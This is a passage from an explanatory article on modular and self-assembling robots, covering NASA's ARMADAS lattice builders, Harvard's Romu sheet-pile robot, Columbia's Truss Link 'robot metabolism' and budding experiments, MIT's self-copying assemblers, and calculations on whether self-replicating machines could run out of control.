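Ritter and colleagues report that ARMADAS robots have since installed working solar panels with electrical connections, and that the fastening robot can route wiring through the lattice. In April 2025, Robotics and Automation News (2025) reported that HEBI Robotics had signed an agreement with NASA's Ames Research Center to help develop robots that build on this work. In *Automated Reconfigurable Mission Adaptive Digital Assembly Systems (ARMADAS)*, Cheung and Glass suggest that the lattice could also reinforce concrete made from lunar soil.

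NASA is now working with M3 Engineering & Technology, an Arizona firm that designs remote industrial and scientific sites. Ritter and colleagues want to use the system on Earth first, both because it would be useful there and to prove it before it goes into space. Their designs, which are computer models, include towers, bridges, supports for cavern roofs and structures that hold back soil. Some contain floating or misaligned groups of voxels that the designers still have to correct.

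The building site poses harder problems. Real ground is uneven, and surveys of it contain errors. The demonstration models stand on feet that people attach by hand. A large structure would also need more voxels than one vehicle could deliver, so some system would have to unload each shipment and feed the voxels to the robots. In the laboratory, a person loaded the cargo robot.

Another NASA centre, Langley, has proposed a test in more realistic conditions. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA seeks partners for autonomous lunar robotic construction demo* (2026) describes a plan for robots to build a structure in a vacuum chamber with artificial lunar soil in fiscal year 2028. One candidate structure is a barrier against the dust and rock that a landing spacecraft's engines throw up. The robots might weld the parts or join them mechanically. In February 2026 the agency was looking for partners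 to supply a robot arm or a vehicle.

ASTRA, a California Institute of Technology experiment funded by DARPA, has already assembled part of an antenna frame in space, where nobody could reach in to free a stuck part. Caltech (2026) announced its success on 5 November. The machine went into orbit on 30 March with two finished sections of the ring-shaped frame and built a third from tubes and joints. A complete antenna would need 11 sections, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Caltech ASTRA robot assembles a structure in orbit for the first time*.

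DARPA had said the experiment would involve no human engagement once it was in orbit, but engineers supervised the assembly. They had seven or eight chances a day to contact the spacecraft, each lasting about 15 minutes. They studied photographs, reproduced problems on a duplicate machine in their laboratory and sent new commands. Andrew Detor, who manages the programme at DARPA, said in New Atlas' *A robot just built a structure in space for the first time* that the assembly used "no complicated robotics or advanced algorithms".

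ASTRA and ARMADAS both succeed by keeping the robot's surroundings simple. The ASTRA machine moved along three straight axes inside a box, with every part in a known dispenser. It completed its section without anyone having to fix an error by hand, which is encouraging, but one section is a much smaller job than the 256 voxels ARMADAS assembled.

### Romu and barriers in soil

Most useful structures on Earth have to be fixed to the ground, but work on construction robots has tended to neglect this step. Melenbrink, Rinderspacher and colleagues (2020) observe in *Autonomous anchoring for robotic construction* that automation has concentrated on conventional earthmoving machines or on assembling the parts above ground. Melenbrink's team at Harvard's Wyss Institute began developing Romu to prepare sites and lay foundations for the institute's earlier building robots, including TERMES, a group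 of termite-inspired robots that built with special bricks.

Romu works with sheet piles, long metal sheets that builders drive upright into the ground and lock together at the edges. According to Boettner's *Laying the ground for robotic strategies in environmental protection*, sheet piles contain floods and erosion along riverbanks, hold back slopes, and form small dams that keep soil in place in dry regions. The potential demand is large. Harvard Gazette's *Romu the robot in the sand* (2019) cites an estimate that land degradation costs up to $10 trillion a year worldwide.

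Romu has four wheels, each on an actuator that can raise or lower that corner of the body. This keeps the body level on rough ground so the piles go in straight. The Engineer's *Romu robot piles into construction tasks* describes the pile-driving cycle. Romu raises its body, grips a pile and lowers itself, pressing the pile down with its weight while a vibrating hammer helps drive it into the soil. It then grips the pile higher up and repeats the movement, so it can drive piles much taller than its range of motion. When one pile is deep enough, Romu moves forward and drives the next so that the two interlock. If it runs out of piles, it may go back to a store for more, according to Robohub's *Laying the ground for robotic strategies in environmental protection*.

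Using the robot's weight to drive piles saves energy, because conventional pile-driving machines apply only a fraction of their weight to the pile. But if the soil resists more than the robot's weight and hammer can overcome, the robot will lift itself off the ground instead of pushing the pile in. A small Romu therefore suits sand and loose soil better than stony ground or the deep foundations of a large flood wall.

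In *Autonomous Sheet Pile Driving Robots for Soil Stabilization*, Melenbrink and Werfel (2019) measured how different hardware settings affected pile driving and showed the robot working autonomously in a controlled setting and on a beach. The beach test is better evidence for outdoor use than anything from ARMADAS, which has worked only on its own lattice in a laboratory.

The evidence that robots can protect against erosion is weaker because it comes from simulation. Melenbrink and Werfel simulated a small group of robots that either built with sheet piles or sprayed a substance to stabilise the soil, and calculated how much each method reduced erosion by water. Driving a few piles into a beach doesn't show that a long wall would survive a flood, because water can seep through the joints, scour the soil from the foot of the wall or flow round its ends.

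Romu could also do damage even when it works as designed. A robot that drives metal into the ground can cut a buried cable or gas pipe if its map is out of date. A barrier that keeps a river off one bank may send more water over the other, and robots that can build one overnight would give the people living there little time to object. Someone with legal responsibility for the river should therefore approve the line of the wall before the first pile goes in, after which the robot can drive the piles by itself.

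### Which jobs need self-assembly

Maintaining a pipeline, dam or power grid requires a lot of inspection, which an ordinary robot can usually do. It has to reach the surface, carry the right sensor and record where it finds faults. Several robots can cover more ground, as the OFFSET researchers suggested, but they have no reason to fasten together, since extra joints would only add places to fail. The main exception is a route that no single body shape can follow, such as a pipe that narrows halfway along. A machine like Cai and colleagues' crawler, which turns itself into a snake, might then be worth the added complexity.

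Repair normally requires a strong arm, a suitable tool and the correct spare part. A robot doesn't need to assemble itself to clamp a leaking pipe, replace a damaged insulator or close a gap in a riverbank. Romu, for example, is a single, fairly conventional vehicle that can build a continuous barrier from interlocking parts.

Building from small blocks makes sense when the structure is too big to deliver in one piece and the site is too dangerous or remote for a crew. It is a poor choice in an emergency. An ARMADAS wall 10 metres long, 90 cm high and one voxel thick would need 99 voxels, which would take nearly 39 hours to place at the speed of the test, and water would run through it. Sandbags or a ready-made barrier delivered by truck would be far quicker. NASA is funding the lattice because it is better suited to structures that have to last for years and change purpose with nobody nearby.

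Even fewer cases require units that move and join by themselves. The strongest case is building on water, where a builder robot has nothing firm to stand on until the first part of the platform exists. Floating units must also hold their position against wind and current while they connect, so some of them will need engines anyway. On land, a builder robot can usually carry the blocks into place.

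## Robots that grow by taking in parts: the Columbia experiments

In July 2025 a team at Columbia University reported a robot whose body grows as it takes in more parts, unlike ARMADAS robots, which enlarge a structure but stay the same themselves. Motorised bars crawled together and folded into a pyramid, which then picked up another bar to use as a walking stick. In October 2026 the same laboratory reported two robots that each built a copy of itself from spare modules. The results are good evidence that the hardware can join, fold and let go, but because a person steered the machines in both projects, they are weak evidence that such a robot could grow or repair itself alone.

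### What counts as robot metabolism

Living things take in material, build with it and get rid of waste, while an ordinary robot keeps the body it left the factory with. Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues (2025), in *Robot metabolism*, use that phrase for the equivalent process in machines and set two criteria for it:

1. The robot must grow using only its own abilities. No outside system may actively give it physical help, except other robots made of the same components.
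2. The robot may receive only energy and material from outside, and the material must be robots or robot parts. Nobody may supply a new type of component.

A lattice built by ARMADAS would fail the first criterion, because the robots that build it are made of different parts. A slope or a ledge is allowed, since it doesn't actively help. The criteria do not require a robot to direct itself, so the process still qualifies as robot metabolism if a person chooses every movement.

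Wyder and colleagues argue that robots can keep adapting their bodies only if they consist of a few types of simple module. They point out that life makes countless proteins from about 20 amino acids. The comparison is weakest on scale, because a robot made of seven large bars can rearrange itself in only a few ways. The team hopes eventually to build each robot from millions of microscopic modules.

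### The Truss Link

The Columbia module, called a Truss Link, is a bar 28 cm long that weighs 280 g. Two motors can extend it to 43 cm by pushing its ends outwards. It also carries batteries, a small computer and a WiFi antenna. The materials for one link cost more than $200.

Each end of the bar contains a magnetic ball 1.27 cm across that can turn freely. The ball turns until it attracts its neighbour, whereas fixed magnets would repel each other if like poles faced. Links can therefore join at a wide range of angles without precise alignment, and several can meet at one point. To detach, a link contracts fully, which draws the magnet back inside the tip and weakens its pull. When the link extends again, a spring returns the magnet to the tip.

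This makes docking much easier than with the hooks on the Pennsylvania boats, but the joint is weak. Two connected tips come apart at about 13.7 newtons, the weight of 1.4 kg or of five links. An ARMADAS fastener holds 58 times as much. The problem gets worse as robots get larger, because every link adds the same weight while each extra magnet at a joint adds less strength.

### From single bars to a walking tetrahedron

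The main experiment took place on a carpeted track about 4 metres long, with adjustable slopes and a 30 cm drop partway down. Six links started at the top and a seventh lay further along. They went through four steps:

1. Three links joined end to end to form a triangle, and the other three met at one point to form a star.
2. The triangle connected to the star, making a flat diamond with one link trailing behind as a tail.
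3. The diamond crawled off the ledge, leaned against a weighted cardboard cylinder and folded until its tail met its tip. This produced a tetrahedron, a pyramid with four triangular faces and six edges.
4. The tetrahedron connected to the seventh link, toppled over to lift it off the ground, and swung it inside its body to push itself along.

The robot can topple only if its links stretch enough to shift its weight. The team calculated that the links had to extend by at least 41.5% of their shortest length, and those in the finished design extend by 53%.

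Each new shape could do something that the previous one could not. The speeds below are calculated from the step lengths and times that Wyder and colleagues report for a 10-degree downward slope.

| Shape | Links | New ability | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single link | 1 | Crawls forwards and backwards | 1.6 mm/s |
| Triangle | 3 | Steers round an obstacle | 0.4 mm/s |
| Diamond with tail | 6 | Crosses a 2.5 cm threshold | No figure |
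| Tetrahedron | 6 | Topples over a 2.5 cm square bar | 1.8 mm/s |
| Tetrahedron with walking stick | 7 | Moves faster downhill | 3.0 mm/s |

Growth sometimes slowed the robot. The triangle moved at a quarter of the speed of a single link because it was heavier and its links pushed at awkward angles.

### Where the 66.5% speed gain comes from

The team's best-known figure is that the walking stick made the tetrahedron more than 66.5% faster. Speed is the distance covered in one step cycle divided by the time the cycle takes, and both versions of the robot have a body length of 24.5 cm:

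- Without the stick: 0.2674 body lengths × 24.5 cm ÷ 36 s = 0.182 cm/s
- With the stick: 0.1979 body lengths × 24.5 cm ÷ 16 s = 0.303 cm/s

The robot with the stick covers 26% less ground per cycle, but it is faster overall because it completes 2.25 cycles in the time the other robot takes to complete one.

The faster robot was also less consistent. It kept turning away from the slope and sliding sideways, so the standard deviation of its step was about 75% of the average step, compared with 2% for the plain tetrahedron. The team left out video in which a robot got stuck or crawled off the track, so the averages describe successful movement only. Even with those failures excluded, the fastest robot would travel about 11 metres in an hour, downhill on carpet.

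### How hard the tetrahedron was to form

Folding the flat diamond into a tetrahedron was the hardest step. The tail is attached at only one end and swings freely, which Wyder and colleagues compare to balancing an upside-down pendulum. Over 37 attempts, the team moved and tilted the cylinder and flattened the carpet, while the operator learned to use the controls. The first success came on the sixth attempt after the last adjustment.

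The team then tested whether a tetrahedron could help make another one. The finished robot stood on a raised platform and lowered its walking stick through a slot. Below, a triangle and a star had joined at one point. The upper robot caught that point and lifted it, and the star's two free links moved until they met the triangle's other corners. The upper robot had to brace its stick against the edge of the slot because a whole tetrahedron weighs more than one magnetic joint can hold.

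The team ran 61 trials to explore different arrangements. After the last change, three of ten attempts produced a tetrahedron. Operator error, low batteries and lost WiFi connections caused many of the failures. Wyder and colleagues conclude that help from another robot makes the shape easier to form. That is plausible, but three successes in ten are not clearly better than one in six, because such small samples could easily differ by chance.

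### What happened when the links moved at random

Because an operator's skill could make a difficult shape seem easy to form, the team also ran 2,000 simulations in which six links received random motor commands for 20 minutes. The diamond with a tail appeared in 44.3% of the runs, and no run produced a tetrahedron. A separate triangle and star existed at the same time in only 9.2% of the runs, so most of the diamonds must have formed by a different route from the one in the physical experiment.

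Two features of the simulation probably helped the diamond. The links started close together, as they had on the real track, and the model simplified the magnets. It calculated the force between each pair as

F = k × a₁a₂ / r²

where r is the distance between them, k is a constant, and a₁ and a₂ run from 0 for a fully retracted magnet to 1 for an exposed one. Adding up these pairs overestimates the force wherever more than two tips meet, according to the supplement to Wyder and colleagues' preprint, *Robot Metabolism* (2024). Three of the joints in the diamond have three tips each.

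Wyder and colleagues reason that more runs would eventually have produced a tetrahedron, because a person had managed to make one. They infer that links could "grow" on their own even by moving at random. This may be true in principle, but with no successes in 2,000 runs, the chance of success is unlikely to be above about 0.15% per run. Even at that rate, forming a tetrahedron would take an average of more than nine days of continuous random movement. A robot that has to grow within a useful time needs a controller that tracks where its parts are.

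### Shedding and replacing a dead link

Each link is programmed to contract fully when its battery runs low, which makes it let go of its neighbours. This lets a robot drop a link before the link becomes dead weight. Wyder and colleagues liken the process to programmed cell death in animals.

In the demonstration, the tetrahedron first connected to a replacement link lying on the slope. About half a minute later, its old walking stick contracted, dropped off and rolled away. The robot toppled forwards and then to the right to bring the new link into position, picked it up, and was walking with it after a little over six minutes. Judged by its movements alone, the robot repaired itself, since a working part replaced a discarded one.

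The team staged the failure by triggering the old link's shutdown sequence instead of waiting for its battery to run down. A link detaches by using its motors to pull its magnets in, so one with a jammed motor or a sudden loss of power could stay attached. The robot also had its replacement before it lost the old part, and it needed the slope to pick the new one up. The walking stick is also the easiest link to lose. Without one of its six edges, a tetrahedron would become two hinged triangles and probably collapse before it could reach a spare.

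Another test dealt with broken joints rather than broken links. A triangle, a star and a diamond each crawled off the 30 cm ledge, and the team tried to reassemble any that had separated in the fall. They kept the drop low to avoid damaging the links. All three shapes recovered at least once. The diamond split into a triangle and a star, with the star on top, and took several minutes to re-form. In other attempts, links flew down the ramp or rolled out of reach. Wyder and colleagues give no success rate.

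### A person operated the links throughout

The operator used a keyboard connected to a laptop, which sent commands to the links over WiFi. Number keys selected links, arrow keys extended or contracted them, and other keys started short scripted sequences for repeated movements such as crawling or toppling. The robots were therefore teleoperated on the four-level scale.

A link measures its battery voltage and how far its motors have moved, but it has no camera or other sensor to detect another link. So when the robot "found" a link, a person had seen it and steered the robot there.

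The software also had to be set up for the spare in advance. The control program in the 2024 preprint waits for all the links to connect to the laptop before it accepts commands, then numbers them by their identity codes. Each link's number determines where it must go in the diamond or tetrahedron, and the ready-made movements work only if every link is in the right place. A stray link could therefore snap onto the robot without becoming a useful part of it.

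Wyder and colleagues plan to add sensors and to use search algorithms and reinforcement learning to discover body shapes and ways of moving. The Brighter Side of News' *Flexible TeCoBot robots link up to climb, carry objects and change shape* describes flexible robots from Colorado State University that use a camera and visual markers to approach and dock with each other automatically. People still controlled the robots' rearrangement sequences remotely, so deciding what to build is less automated than docking.

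### Robotic Budding: one robot makes another

The Truss Links combined into larger robots, but those robots did not produce others of the same kind. *Robotic Budding* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes robots that do, built from a different module made of two triangular segments connected by a pair of motorised joints. Magnets line the module's outer edges, and it can fold from a flat sheet into a three-dimensional form. Three modules make a robot that the team calls a "trilobite", and five make a "seal".

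An operator watched the robot and steered it with commands to step forward, turn left or turn right. The five-module seal collected five loose modules one by one. These lay flat at first, then folded into a second seal while still attached. A prepared sequence made the two bodies push and pull against each other until the magnets between them separated. The operator then made the new seal turn a few times to show that it could move by itself. The three-module robot did the same with three loose modules.

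Zhang and colleagues write the process as

R(O) + E → R(O ∪ E) → R(O) + R(E)

where O is the parent's original set of modules, E is the set it collects, and R means a connected robot made from that set. The parent and the spares become one large robot, which then separates into two. To check which modules ended up where, the team uses a simple index:

σ = (original modules still in the parent + collected modules in the copy) / 2n

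Here n is the number of modules in one robot. For the seal, σ is (5 + 5) / 10 = 1. If the parent had swapped one of its modules with the copy, σ would be (4 + 4) / 10 = 0.8. Because σ is 1, the team describes the process as budding, in which a parent keeps its body and grows a separate offspring, rather than as splitting in half.

This counts as self-replication, but the evidence is one success for each shape. Zhang and colleagues report neither a failure rate nor how long the process took, and the operator judged by eye whether modules had docked. The copy has the same hardware as its parent, but the team has not tested whether it can copy itself. Because that test is missing, a person did the steering, and the supply of finished modules was fixed, the experiment provides little evidence about whether copying could run out of control.

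### Robots that "eat" other robots

Columbia Engineering's announcement of the 2025 work, *Robots that Grow by Consuming Other Robots*, describes robots that can "grow," "heal" and improve themselves, but doesn't mention the operator. Many journalists then wrote as if the robots had acted alone. Discover Magazine describes researchers who "watched as the robots self-assembled". Min (2025), in *Cannibal robot?*, writes that the robot can "detect and merge with" nearby pieces, although the links have no sensors that could detect them.

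In the experiments, a triangular robot joined a star-shaped one, and a tetrahedral robot picked up a loose link. The same operator controlled all the robots, and none of them pulled a link out of another robot that was still holding it. The Independent nevertheless reported a robot that "grows and heals by consuming other robots", which suggests that one robot overpowers another and takes it apart.

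404 Media's *Pentagon Funded Experiment Develops Robots that Change by ‘Consuming’ Other Robots* claims that the whole moves faster "with each piece consumed", which the slow triangle contradicts. The headline is right that the Pentagon funded the work but could mislead readers about the purpose of the funding. DARPA was one of the funders, through a programme called TRADES. DARPA (2021) describes TRADES as an effort to develop design software for 3D printing and new materials, with Columbia as one of seven groups creating the tools. One intended use was to design spare parts in the field when the usual material was not available, which is a kind of repair but very different from building a robot that scavenges.

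Some coverage was more careful. Live Science's *Watch this robot 'cannibal' grow bigger and stronger by consuming smaller robots* gives both criteria for robot metabolism and notes a mix of automated and controlled behaviour. A year later, Parolari (2026), in *Un robot de Columbia aprendió a “comerse” partes de otros robots*, explained that the robots absorb and reorganise parts rather than really eating them. The headline still claims that a robot "learned" to eat, although people had programmed the movements by hand.

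For anyone assessing a defence proposal, failing to mention the operator is a more serious error than describing the robots as cannibals. A robot that needs an operator, a laptop and a working radio link for every repair saves much less labour than one that can repair itself unaided, and jamming the link would stop the repair.

### Repair from salvaged parts

Soldiers already strip broken vehicles to keep others running. A robot that could do the same would be valuable where spares arrive late or not at all. Suppose two seven-link robots with interchangeable links are damaged, and each link has a 70% chance of still working. The chance that at least one robot is intact is only 16%, but the chance that at least seven of the 14 links work, enough to make one complete robot, is 97%.

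That calculation assumes that the links fail independently and that something can identify, remove and reassemble the good ones without fail. The Columbia experiments are furthest from practical use on these points. Nobody has shown a Truss Link robot testing a part before accepting it, and the links get stuck on uneven ground. Salvaged parts may also share a hidden fault or have nearly empty batteries.

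It is even harder to take parts from machines that weren't designed for salvage. SatNews (2011) reported on DARPA's Phoenix programme, which planned to harvest antennas from retired satellites and attach small new satellites to the antennas. The retired satellites' joints were mostly moulded or welded, so a robot would need tools to grip and cut them. David Barnhart, who managed the programme, compared the remote operator's job to putting several Lego pieces together at once while looking through a telescope.

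A later DARPA project brings new equipment to the satellite instead. DARPA's *Robotic Servicing of Geosynchronous Satellites lifts off* (2026) reports that a spacecraft with two robotic arms left Florida on 21 July 2026. After about a year's journey, it is due to inspect, upgrade and move satellites that have no special fittings for servicing. It will also attach propulsion units that can extend a satellite's life by six years or more. A versatile arm with the right tools can help existing machines, whereas robot metabolism requires the broken machine and the one repairing it to share a design from the start.

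It therefore makes most sense for robots to salvage parts within one fleet of identical machines, at a site that people cannot easily reach. Wyder expects the first uses to be in disaster recovery and space exploration, according to Columbia Engineering. Space is the more convincing use, because rescuers after an earthquake can usually bring in a spare robot faster than a damaged one can rebuild itself. Hod Lipson, who directs the laboratory, argues that people will not be able to maintain all the robots society will depend on. Even if he is right, ordinary robot arms in a workshop could do much of that maintenance without any robot having to rebuild itself.

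### Could a robot absorb a machine it should not?

A robot that uses other robots as material might take parts from one that is still in use, though current hardware largely prevents this. A Truss Link robot can absorb only other Truss Links, and only those connected to the same laptop can do anything useful once attached. Its magnets might stick to a steel tool or a car door, but the robot couldn't take either apart.

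Because a robot can only use compatible parts, machines become less protected from salvage as more of them adopt the same module. If an army, a city and a power company all buy robots with interchangeable parts, salvage becomes more useful, but each owner's robots could also strip the others' machines. A repair robot short of a motor might take one from a pump that looked idle but was waiting for the next flood. This could happen without a malfunction if the robot was instructed to keep working and could not reliably tell a wreck from a machine on standby. Operators could also strip civilian machines on purpose.

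A robot should therefore need the owner's permission, as well as a matching connector, to take a module. The Phoenix plan depended on the consent of the satellites' owners. A working module could check for a digitally signed release before it let go, and a robot could make a similar check to keep out hostile modules. Dead modules, the kind most worth salvaging, cannot check for a release, so the robot would need a list of machines that their owners had written off, or a person to approve each removal. Approval would add little delay for robots as slow as Columbia's, which took more than six minutes to replace one link.

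## Robots that build more robots, and whether copying could run out of control

A robot that builds working copies of itself could multiply by doubling, and one robot would become more than a thousand after ten doublings. Laboratories have shown only the first doubling. In 2024 a robot at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) assembled a second robot from modules that people handed to it, and in 2026 the Columbia robots in *Robotic Budding* each made one copy while a person steered. None of these machines can make a motor, a battery or a computer chip, so they stop multiplying when people stop supplying modules. The larger claims about copying, both hopeful and alarming, rest on simulations and calculations.

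### Von Neumann's scheme

In the late 1940s John von Neumann worked out what a machine needs in order to build another machine as complicated as itself. His design has four parts:

- a constructor (A), which can build any machine from a description if it has the parts
- a copier (B), which duplicates a description without carrying it out
- a controller (C), which runs the constructor and the copier in the right order
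- a description of the other three, written φ(A + B + C)

The controller first gives the description to the constructor, which builds a new A, B and C. It then has the copier duplicate the description, and puts the duplicate into the new machine:

A + B + C + φ(A + B + C) → 2 × [A + B + C + φ(A + B + C)]

The machine uses its description twice, as instructions to follow and as a text to copy. Without a copier, the description would have to contain a description of itself, which would have to contain another, and so on without end. Biologists later found a similar arrangement in living cells, which use their DNA to make proteins and copy it when they divide.

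Von Neumann assumed a store of ready-made parts, and he recognised that the choice of parts determines how much the machine achieves. Joining two finished halves is trivial, while starting from ore would take a whole industry. The modules in today's experiments are much closer to finished halves than to ore. The description and most of the controller are also outside the robot, in a central computer or in the operator's head.

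### What MIT simulated in 2022

*Self-replicating hierarchical modular robotic swarms* (Abdel-Rahman, Cameron and colleagues, 2022) presents the most detailed plan for using robots that copy themselves. It starts from the problem that robots which walk over a structure, as the ARMADAS robots do, become less efficient as it grows. If the side of a cube doubles, the cube contains eight times as many blocks and the average trip is twice as long, so one robot needs about 16 times as long to build it.

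More robots would help, and so would larger robots that carry many blocks in one trip. The team calculated how the building time would grow with each method, assuming automatic feeders that supply the blocks:

| Method | Building time when the cube's side doubles | Blocks placed per hour |
|---|---|---|
| One small robot | 16 times as long | Halves |
| Twice as many small robots | 8 times as long | Stays the same |
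| More robots, in several sizes | 4 times as long | Doubles |

A central computer can therefore have each robot work on the structure, build another robot of the same size, or build a larger one. It works through the possible sequences for a limited stock of robot parts and picks the one that finishes soonest, including the time spent making robots.

The team tried this on a cone 16 blocks high, with robots of three sizes. The largest could carry a cube of 64 blocks but took four times as long per step. For a cone with a finely detailed surface, the most efficient group included only one of the largest robots, because placing small pieces took up most of the time. For a rough cone, several of the largest robots worked best. Per unit of robot hardware, the best groups were 9 to 80% more productive than a single robot. Larger groups always finished sooner, but each robot contributed less.

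All of this took place in software. The team had built one small robot, but showed it copying itself only in an animation and the larger robots only in drawings. Neil Gershenfeld, who directs the MIT centre behind the work, said in the MIT News article *Flocks of assembler robots show potential for making larger structures* that his group was "almost — but not quite" at the point where one robot makes another that walks away. He expected a fully autonomous version to take years.

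### What MIT has built since

The magnets between the modules were too weak for copying. Smith, Abdel-Rahman and Gershenfeld, in *Self-Reconfigurable Robots for Collaborative Discrete Lattice Assembly*, presented in May 2024, replaced them with solder that melts at a low temperature. Each robot consists of eight modules: two grippers, two wrists and four elbows. One robot assembled another as follows:

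1. A person put a module at the feed point, and the robot set it in place. The first module had to contain the new robot's main controller, and the new robot then needed a power connection.
2. The robot stacked further modules on top. The unfinished robot heated each joint to melt the solder, while magnets and shaped guides corrected small errors in alignment.
3. Eventually the builder could no longer reach the top of the stack. It put the seventh module down on the lattice, and the unfinished robot moved over and attached itself.
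4. The unfinished robot moved out of the way so that the builder could fetch the eighth module, then attached that one too.

Each solder joint takes about six minutes to melt and cool, so seven joints take about 42 minutes, plus the time to move modules. The finished pair then built a short overhanging beam, with one robot passing blocks to the other. The beam held a robot's weight but sagged visibly.

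This is good evidence that a robot can assemble a second working robot, but weak evidence for sustained copying, because the team did not have the second robot assemble a third. The robots also walk unreliably. In repeated walking tests, 7.1% of attempts failed, mostly because the robot could not detect that a step had gone wrong. If that is the failure rate per step, a robot has only a 48% chance of taking ten steps in a row without a failure. The copying was also scripted, with a central computer planning every movement in advance.

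The 2024 robots build structures from plain aluminium or plastic blocks, but they build other robots from modules with motors and circuit boards. A robot that ran short of modules therefore could not turn a wall into more robots.

*Hierarchical Discrete Lattice Assembly* describes MILAbot, the most recent MIT machine, which builds structures from ready-joined blocks but does not copy itself. It can carry three blocks at a time, each containing up to 16 unit cells. It drops a block roughly into place, then steps on it until it snaps into the layer below. Two MILAbots built a bench that held two people. The robot assembles about 13 times as much volume per minute as the 2024 machine, largely because 3D printers and people do much of the assembly beforehand. Its motor modules have end plates for solder joints so that one MILAbot could eventually assemble another, but the team has not tested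 this.

| Year | Simulated or drawn | Built and tested |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Copying; robots of three sizes building a cone | One small robot with magnetic joints |
| 2024 | Larger robots; two robots building a span | One robot assembling a second; both building a beam |
| 2025 | Larger groups building cubes | Two robots building a bench, without copying |

### The US Army Research Laboratory's part

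The Army Research Laboratory helped fund the 2022 study, along with NASA and the MIT centre's sponsors, and one of the study's five authors, Christopher Cameron, worked at the laboratory. Abdel-Rahman and colleagues propose civilian or general uses: car assembly lines, aircraft parts and structures that protect against earthquakes. MIT News reports that DARPA was also interested in structures to protect coasts from erosion and rising seas.

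A related project has a clearer military use. Smith and colleagues cite a 2022 paper, also co-written by Cameron, on assembling drones from similar electronic blocks, with rivets instead of magnets where the joints must be stronger. An army could use such blocks to make different aircraft from one stock of parts, but the aircraft would not need to copy themselves. The 2025 paper lists only the MIT centre's sponsors as funders. The Army is therefore known only to have supported early research, not a programme to build self-copying military robots.

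### When another robot is worth building

Suppose a structure needs 10,000 blocks and a robot places one every 24 minutes, the average in the ARMADAS test. One robot would need 4,000 hours. Suppose too that a robot can build a copy of itself from 50 blocks at the same speed, which takes 20 hours. If every robot makes a copy, the number of robots doubles every 20 hours. With k doublings before work on the structure begins, the total time in hours is

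T(k) = 20k + 4,000 / 2ᵏ

| Doublings (k) | Robots | Hours of copying | Hours of building | Total hours | Blocks used for new robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 0 |
| 3 | 8 | 60 | 500 | 560 | 350 |
| 5 | 32 | 100 | 125 | 225 | 1,550 |
| 6 | 64 | 120 | 62.5 | 182.5 | 3,150 |
| 7 | 128 | 140 | 31 | 171 | 6,350 |
| 8 | 256 | 160 | 16 | 176 | 12,750 |

The fastest plan makes 128 robots and takes about 171 hours, or just over a week, compared with five and a half months for one robot working alone. Another doubling is worthwhile only if it saves more than the 20 hours it takes. Going from 64 robots to 128 saves 31 hours of building, but going from 128 to 256 saves less than 16.

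Most of the benefit of building more robots comes early. Stopping at 32 robots takes only 54 hours longer than the fastest plan and saves 4,800 blocks, nearly half as many as the structure contains. A builder who has to pay for motors would stop even sooner, unless the robots could be reused on another job.

The formula leaves out the supply of parts, the length of the trips and faults. With 128 robots, a new block is needed every 11 seconds. People have supplied the blocks by hand so far, although MILAbot's designers suggest a conveyor belt. The 24-minute average would also rise on a much larger structure because the robots would have to walk further. In the MILAbot simulations, adding robots gave a less than proportional gain because each one had to build its own staircase.

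Faults are the most serious omission. The ARMADAS system needed somebody to handle a robot about every 37 minutes. If each of 128 robots needed help that often, somebody would have to help one every 17 seconds. At five minutes per repair, about 17 people would have to work without a break. Copying would also increase the total number of repairs to about 10,600, compared with 6,500 for a single robot, because the robots spend 2,540 hours building one another as well as 4,000 hours on the structure.

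At the same fault rate, such robots are far from being able to multiply without people. A population of copying machines grows only if each machine makes, on average, more than one working copy before it breaks down. If faults occur at random and the first one stops a robot for good, each robot needs a better than even chance of surviving the 20 hours it takes to make a copy. That requires an average of at least 20 / ln 2, or about 29 hours, between faults, roughly 47 times the ARMADAS figure of 37 minutes. At the ARMADAS rate, a robot's chance of finishing even one copy unaided would be less than one in a trillion.

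### The argument that copying could run away

People feared runaway copying before any of these robots existed. The physicist Freeman Dyson raised the concern in a 1972 lecture, and was perhaps one of the first scientists to do so, according to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004). The best-known version is in K. Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986), a book about molecular nanotechnology, the proposed use of tiny machines to build things with molecular precision. Drexler warned that artificial "bacteria" could spread like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". People soon called this the grey goo problem.

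The argument requires a machine that can live off its surroundings, carries its own instructions and copies itself faster than anything destroys it. If such a machine existed, the arithmetic would be alarming. Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, worked it through for machines that consume living things, a process he calls ecophagy. The mass of the machines after time t is

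M(t) = M₀ × e^(t/τ)

where M₀ is the mass of the first machine and τ is the time needed to make a copy. Freitas estimated that the smallest possible machine would have a mass of 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ kg and might copy itself in 100 seconds. The carbon in all living things could support about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kg of such machines. Growth from one mass to the other takes about 76 times τ, or 7,600 seconds, which is little more than two hours. The fastest bacteria need 15 to 20 minutes to divide, and they can digest only certain foods.

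### Freitas's limits on runaway copying

Freitas then examined what would slow the machines down. If they started from one place and drifted at 10 metres a second, they would need about a month to cover the Earth. An attacker could cut this to six hours by releasing them at 10,000 evenly spread sites. Shortages of particular elements would also slow copying. The designs Freitas examined contain a much higher proportion of sulphur than living things do, so waiting for enough of it could make copying up to 41 times slower, although other designs might need less.

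Heat sets a stricter limit. Breaking down living matter and rebuilding it as machines releases energy, and the Earth can lose heat to space only at a rate that depends on its temperature. If the last doubling releases energy E, the shortest time it can take is

t = E / (4πR²εσT⁴ − P)

Here R is the Earth's radius, T its surface temperature in kelvins, P the power it absorbs from the sun, ε how readily the surface gives off heat, and σ a physical constant. The first term in the brackets is the heat the Earth radiates at temperature T. Machines can therefore work faster only by making the planet hotter.

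Freitas assumed that making a kilogram of machines releases 100 megajoules, in line with foreseeable designs. If the machines warmed the Earth by only 4°C, they would need about 20 months to consume all living matter. At an average surface temperature of 27°C, the last doubling would take about four months, and at the boiling point of water about 12 days. Slow machines would also have to outpace plant regrowth, which Freitas estimated would require removing between 0.4% and 10% of all living matter each year.

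He concluded that people would have time to notice the heat and respond. This is more reassuring about the speed of an attack than about its outcome. Physics sets the heat limit, but how strict it is depends on how efficient the machines are. At 0.1 megajoules per kilogram, which Drexler considered theoretically possible, the last doubling could take about 1,000 seconds without boiling the oceans. Freitas replies that nobody knows how to design such a machine.

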